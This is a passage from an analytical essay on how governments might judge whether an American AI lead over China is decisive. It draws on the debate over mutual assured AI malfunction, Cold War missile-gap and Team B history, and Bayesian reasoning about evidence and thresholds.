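Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, which would leave a long period of uncertainty. She assumes governments could follow one another's progress through published tests, the size of training runs and disclosures about models, and she does not ask companies to reveal their code. She admits that a state might put itself at a disadvantage if it disclosed this information while its rival hid its own, so she suggests small steps that each side can verify.

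Her argument depends more on openness than on speed. Suppose an intelligence service's information is always three months old. If the rival improves by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the service underestimates it by 3.5 points. If the rival improves twice as fast, the error grows to seven points. A faster race without better information would therefore shorten the dangerous period but lead to larger errors during it.

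Miles Brundage predicted in the same collection that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, governments have little time left to negotiate any kind of transparency. He also complains that companies used to hold finished models for many months but now give outside testers only days or weeks. This shorter delay is bad for safety, but it makes released models a more current guide to what companies have in-house. When American companies withheld models in 2026, released models became a less current guide.

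### The dispute over mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a scheme of threatened sabotage that requires rivals to observe each other's progress. Each state must recognise a bid for AI dominance without mistaking ordinary research for one.

Oscar Delaney of IAPS divides the prediction that Chinese attacks will make Washington back down into three claims. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that Washington will back down. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims are true.

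Delaney thinks China would probably notice an American breakthrough if it unfolded over months or years. A much faster one might take China by surprise, while a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. He adds that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could have good information about American laboratories and still fail to see its importance.

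Critics doubt that any government could know when to act. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the scheme in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that intelligence about a rival's AI would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* calls the scheme's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, says they are less clear than the line in nuclear deterrence. Delaney points out that the side in the lead could enlarge its training runs gradually, so that its rival never saw a sudden jump.

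*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line and expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for a rival to respond. They also argue that a vague threat can deter. For example, the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks might bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

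Supporters of MAIM are right that abandoning it would not make AI programmes easier to see. But a government that has threatened sabotage is under pressure to act on poor evidence, while one that relies on protecting its own forces can wait for better evidence. It is also hard to detect when a rival has crossed MAIM's red line, because automated researchers and customer services can run in the same data centre. Inspections might help if both countries agreed to them in advance. Otherwise, MAIM depends on leaving laboratories somewhat open to foreign spies. Delaney notes that supporters might therefore want companies to stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, but the same weakness would help a rival steal the models.

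Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any such deterrence to be temporary, because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields. A government would then have longer to adapt but no single moment to detect.

### How satellites settled the missile gap

American governments have misjudged a rival's lead before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile, and soon afterwards it launched the first two artificial satellites. American agencies responded with an estimate that said the Soviet programme might already be a crash effort. CIA (1975) dates the "missile gap" controversy from that estimate.

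A US intelligence estimate issued in February 1960 predicted that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In August 1960 the agencies produced a new estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. They could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the test range, so they relied partly on what they knew of Soviet strategy and industry. They outlined three possible programmes, which would produce 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy preferred the lowest figure, the director of central intelligence the middle one and the Air Force the highest.

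The Army's intelligence chief objected that the failure to find launch sites was evidence, and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The strength of that evidence depended on how much of the country the Americans had searched. If there were 10 sites and photographs covered a tenth of the likely area, the chance of finding none would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, so finding none would not prove much. If photographs covered half the area, the chance would be 0.1 per cent. Gresham recounts that American spy flights over the Soviet Union had ended in May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down a U-2.

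Later that August, an American Corona satellite returned the first photographs taken from orbit over the Soviet Union. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half the areas where missiles were most likely to be, according to *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), another estimate in the State Department's collection. They cut their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers:

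| Estimate | Launchers in 1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted 1959, issued February 1960 | 140–200 | – |
| August 1960 | 50–200, depending on the agency | 200, 400 or 700 |
| CIA briefing, May 1961 | 50–100 | up to 450 not excluded |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The CIA briefing lists the Army and Navy's figure of 50 for mid-1961 and the Air Force's 200. Later evidence suggests that the Soviet Union had only about four operational launchers outside its test range, so even the September count was too high. The new forecast was much more accurate than the old ones. A later estimate in the State Department's records put the number of operational launchers on 1 October 1963 at 105 to 120, less than a third of the 400 that the CIA's director had favoured.

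Settling the question took nearly four years from the 1957 estimate and about 13 months from the first satellite photographs. The photographs were the most important evidence because early Soviet missiles needed large, fixed launch sites, although the CIA's history also credits spies and intercepted communications. AI has no close equivalent to those sites. A data centre is more like a missile factory than a launcher, because counting data centres shows how much a country could produce but not what it has produced or can use.

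The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* adds that the supposed gap came from comparing planned American forces with mistaken projections of Soviet ones. An analyst who compares today's American models with a forecast of next year's Chinese models risks the same error.

### The vulnerable missiles of the 1970s

The Soviet force did eventually become very large. An estimate on The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, put the number of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers at 1,527 in October 1972. The United States had 1,054. Later in the decade the Soviet Union deployed missiles that each carried several accurate warheads. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, and others feared that part of this force could soon destroy nearly all of America's land-based missiles in their silos, and this was the original window of vulnerability.

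In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, let panels of outside experts challenge the official estimates using the same secret information. The best known panel, Team B, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the CIA had paid too much attention to weapons and too little to Soviet intentions, and that Moscow was seeking superiority. The complaint had some basis, since American agencies had underestimated the Soviet build-up of the late 1960s.

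Team B itself handled evidence poorly. It found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one anyway. It thought there might be 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number. Anne Hessing Cahn, who studied the declassified report in the 1990s, found that its claims about weapons were largely wrong. Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, concluded that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate had proved wrong and had exaggerated the danger. Pipes continued to defend Team B's account of Soviet intentions.

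The danger to the silos depended heavily on how accurate Soviet warheads were. A standard formula gives a silo's chance of surviving one warhead as

0.5^((*r*/*e*)²),

where *r* is the distance within which the warhead destroys the silo, and *e* is the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land. Suppose each warhead had a 70 per cent chance of destroying its silo, and the Soviet Union aimed two at each of 1,000 silos. If the shots were independent, about 90 missiles would survive. If *e* were a third larger, each warhead's chance would fall to 49 per cent and about 260 missiles would survive. In 1985 American newspapers reported that the CIA had decided one of the main Soviet missiles was considerably less accurate than it had believed.

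By then a commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, had assessed American forces as a whole. Its report of April 1983 accepted that the silos were becoming vulnerable, but considered whether the bombers and submarines would survive too. Missiles fired from Soviet submarines could reach bomber bases in about 15 minutes, while the land-based missiles needed to destroy silos took about 30. If the Soviet Union launched both at once, the bases would be hit about 15 minutes before the silos, giving the president time to fire the American missiles in them. If it timed the attacks to land together, the bombers would have enough warning to take off. In either case, the American submarines at sea, which carried about half the country's strategic warheads, would survive.

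The commission still recommended putting 100 new MX missiles in existing silos, and its critics regarded the report as a political compromise. Even so, its argument about timing was sound and required no new intelligence. American officials already knew the flight times and the number of submarines when Team B reported in 1976. They took more than six years to accept publicly that the Soviet advantage in land-based missiles, though real, was not decisive. By then, the period of greatest danger that Nitze and others had predicted had already begun.

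### Who gains from exaggeration

The Air Force, which gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, stood to receive most of the money for an American response. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave lower estimates. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the Soviet government encouraged the overestimates by boasting about its missiles and did everything it could to keep real data from the Americans.

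Many sources on AI also have something to gain. American AI companies can describe their lead as large to attract investors, or as small to argue against regulation. A company that wants tighter export controls has reason to say both that China is close and that chips are holding it back. Nvidia gains if officials believe that Chinese chips are nearly as good as its own, because controls then seem pointless. Chinese developers win customers by claiming to have caught up, but may get more state help by complaining of shortages. Their government might exaggerate China's progress for prestige or, as AI Frontiers suggests, conceal it to avoid sabotage. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces the export controls and might want them to succeed.

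Researchers have interests too. RAND's work on the geopolitics of AGI draws on gifts from donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long supported research on the dangers of AI. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings, and the programme published Fearon's sceptical essay. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers and directs the organisation that funds it, but AI Frontiers still published a detailed criticism of his proposal.

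A claim is less informative if the speaker's interests would probably have led them to make it anyway, though that does not make it false. If Nvidia would call Chinese chips competitive whether or not they were, its statement should not change anyone's mind. DeepSeek's detailed accounts of where its models fall short are more informative, although the company also has an interest, since it wants better chips.

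### How much an observation should change the estimate

The value of any piece of evidence can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the window is genuine divided by its probability if the window is not. An analyst multiplies the odds that the window is genuine by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the starting probability that a window is genuine is 5 per cent, as in the earlier example of 10 genuine alarms among 200. The odds are then 1 to 19. Suppose also that China's lag on private tests grows over four flagship releases in a row, and that this is six times as likely if the window is genuine as if it is not. The odds rise to 6 to 19, a probability of 24 per cent, so the window is still probably not genuine despite the strong evidence.

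Suppose instead that China trains a flagship model on its own chips and lags by less than eight months. If the probability of this is 0.2 under a genuine window and 0.7 otherwise, the ratio is 0.29, and the probability of a genuine window falls from 5 per cent to 1.5 per cent. The probabilities in both examples are invented. Analysts should write down their own probabilities before seeing the result, because it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever happened is what a genuine window would produce.

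Analysts must also avoid counting related observations twice. If two observations are independent, each with a ratio of six, the first raises the probability from 5 to 24 per cent and the second raises it to 65. But the second might be that China's lag has grown by three months since it lost access to American models. After four releases with a growing lag, that is almost certain whether or not the window is genuine. If its probability is 0.95 with a genuine window and 0.9 without one, its ratio is only 1.06, and it raises the estimate from 24 to 25 per cent. The same applies when several newspapers repeat one estimate, or when a single larger model improves a company's test scores, revenue and reported productivity.

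Silence about a secret capability is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Suppose China thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the United States has a decisive way of finding Chinese launchers, and that China would have a 10 per cent chance of learning about it if it existed. Hearing nothing would lower China's estimate only to about 4.5 per cent. Team B was right that a lack of evidence doesn't rule out a hidden weapon, but wrong to treat that lack as a sign that the weapon might exist.

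### Indicators and thresholds

The thresholds below are judgements, and another analyst might reasonably set them differently. The last four columns give the expected result under each explanation of an American lead.

| Indicator and threshold | Visible from outside? | Decisive | Lasting but indecisive | Passing | Apparent only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's lag on private tests grows over four flagship releases in a row | yes | likely | possible | unlikely | unlikely |
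| The best American model is at least 15 percentage points ahead on hard tests no developer has seen | yes, for released models | likely | likely | likely at first | unlikely |
| The United States keeps at least seven times China's compute for three years | mostly | likely | likely | unlikely | possible |
| China trains a flagship on its own chips and lags by less than eight months | partly | unlikely | possible | likely | likely |
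| Two flagships after losing access to American models, China's lag is still at least three months longer | partly | likely | likely | unlikely | unlikely |
| American progress doubles in speed for two years without faster growth in compute, and China's does not | partly | likely | possible | unlikely | unlikely |
| American forces find 99 per cent of hidden launchers in surprise exercises with new decoys | no | likely | unlikely | unlikely | unlikely |
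| China would need at least a year longer to protect its nuclear forces than the United States would need to deploy a new threat to them | no | likely | unlikely | unlikely | unlikely |
| The American economy grows by more than 5 per cent a year for three years, and China's growth does not rise | yes, but late | possible | unlikely | unlikely | unlikely |
| China gives up something important that it had refused to concede, with no other clear reason | partly | likely | unlikely | unlikely | unlikely |

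The indicators most visible to outsiders can help rule out a window. For example, if China's lag stayed the same and its developers managed well on domestic chips, a decisive American lead would be hard to believe. These indicators can't confirm a window, because most of them would look similar under a decisive lead and a lasting but indecisive one. The military indicators best distinguish the two, but China could observe them only through spies or by testing its own forces.

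China's best option may be to test its own forces. It can't watch an American exercise, but its analysts can search for Chinese launchers using the best models they have. If they fail, an American model somewhat better than theirs is less likely to succeed. If they find most of the launchers, China has learned of a weakness it can start to correct, whatever the Americans can do.

### False alarms and missed windows

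How sure a government needs to be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *F* be the extra loss from acting when the window is not genuine, and *M* the extra loss from waiting when it is. Acting is better when the probability of a genuine window is greater than

*F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a needless attack on a nuclear-armed rival would be as bad as missing a genuine window, a government would need to think the window more than 50 per cent likely to be genuine before attacking. If it started at 5 per cent, it would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of more than 19. If missing the window would be four times as bad, the threshold would fall to 20 per cent, and one observation with a likelihood ratio of six would be enough. That is uncomfortably little evidence for starting a war, so anyone who claims that missing a window would be much worse should have to justify it.

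A country that loses the sprint to advanced AI might still overtake the winner later, according to the RAND research on resilience. A second-strike force that survived would also limit the loss. Supporters of a race usually assume instead that a missed window could never be put right. A false alarm could do harm even without leading to war. Patell and Guest warn that frightened governments might develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep up. The missile gap helped justify a large expansion of American missile forces in the early 1960s. Some historians think this expansion encouraged the Soviet build-up that caused the next alarm, although Soviet leaders had other reasons to build more missiles.

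A government needs much less evidence to justify defensive measures. Suppose that better protection for command networks would waste 1 unit if the window were not genuine and save 49 if it were. The threshold would be 2 per cent, so even the starting belief of 5 per cent would justify the protection. The Rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller relies on such measures. They also give a government more time to collect evidence, since a country whose forces can survive a surprise attack does not have to act on the first warning.
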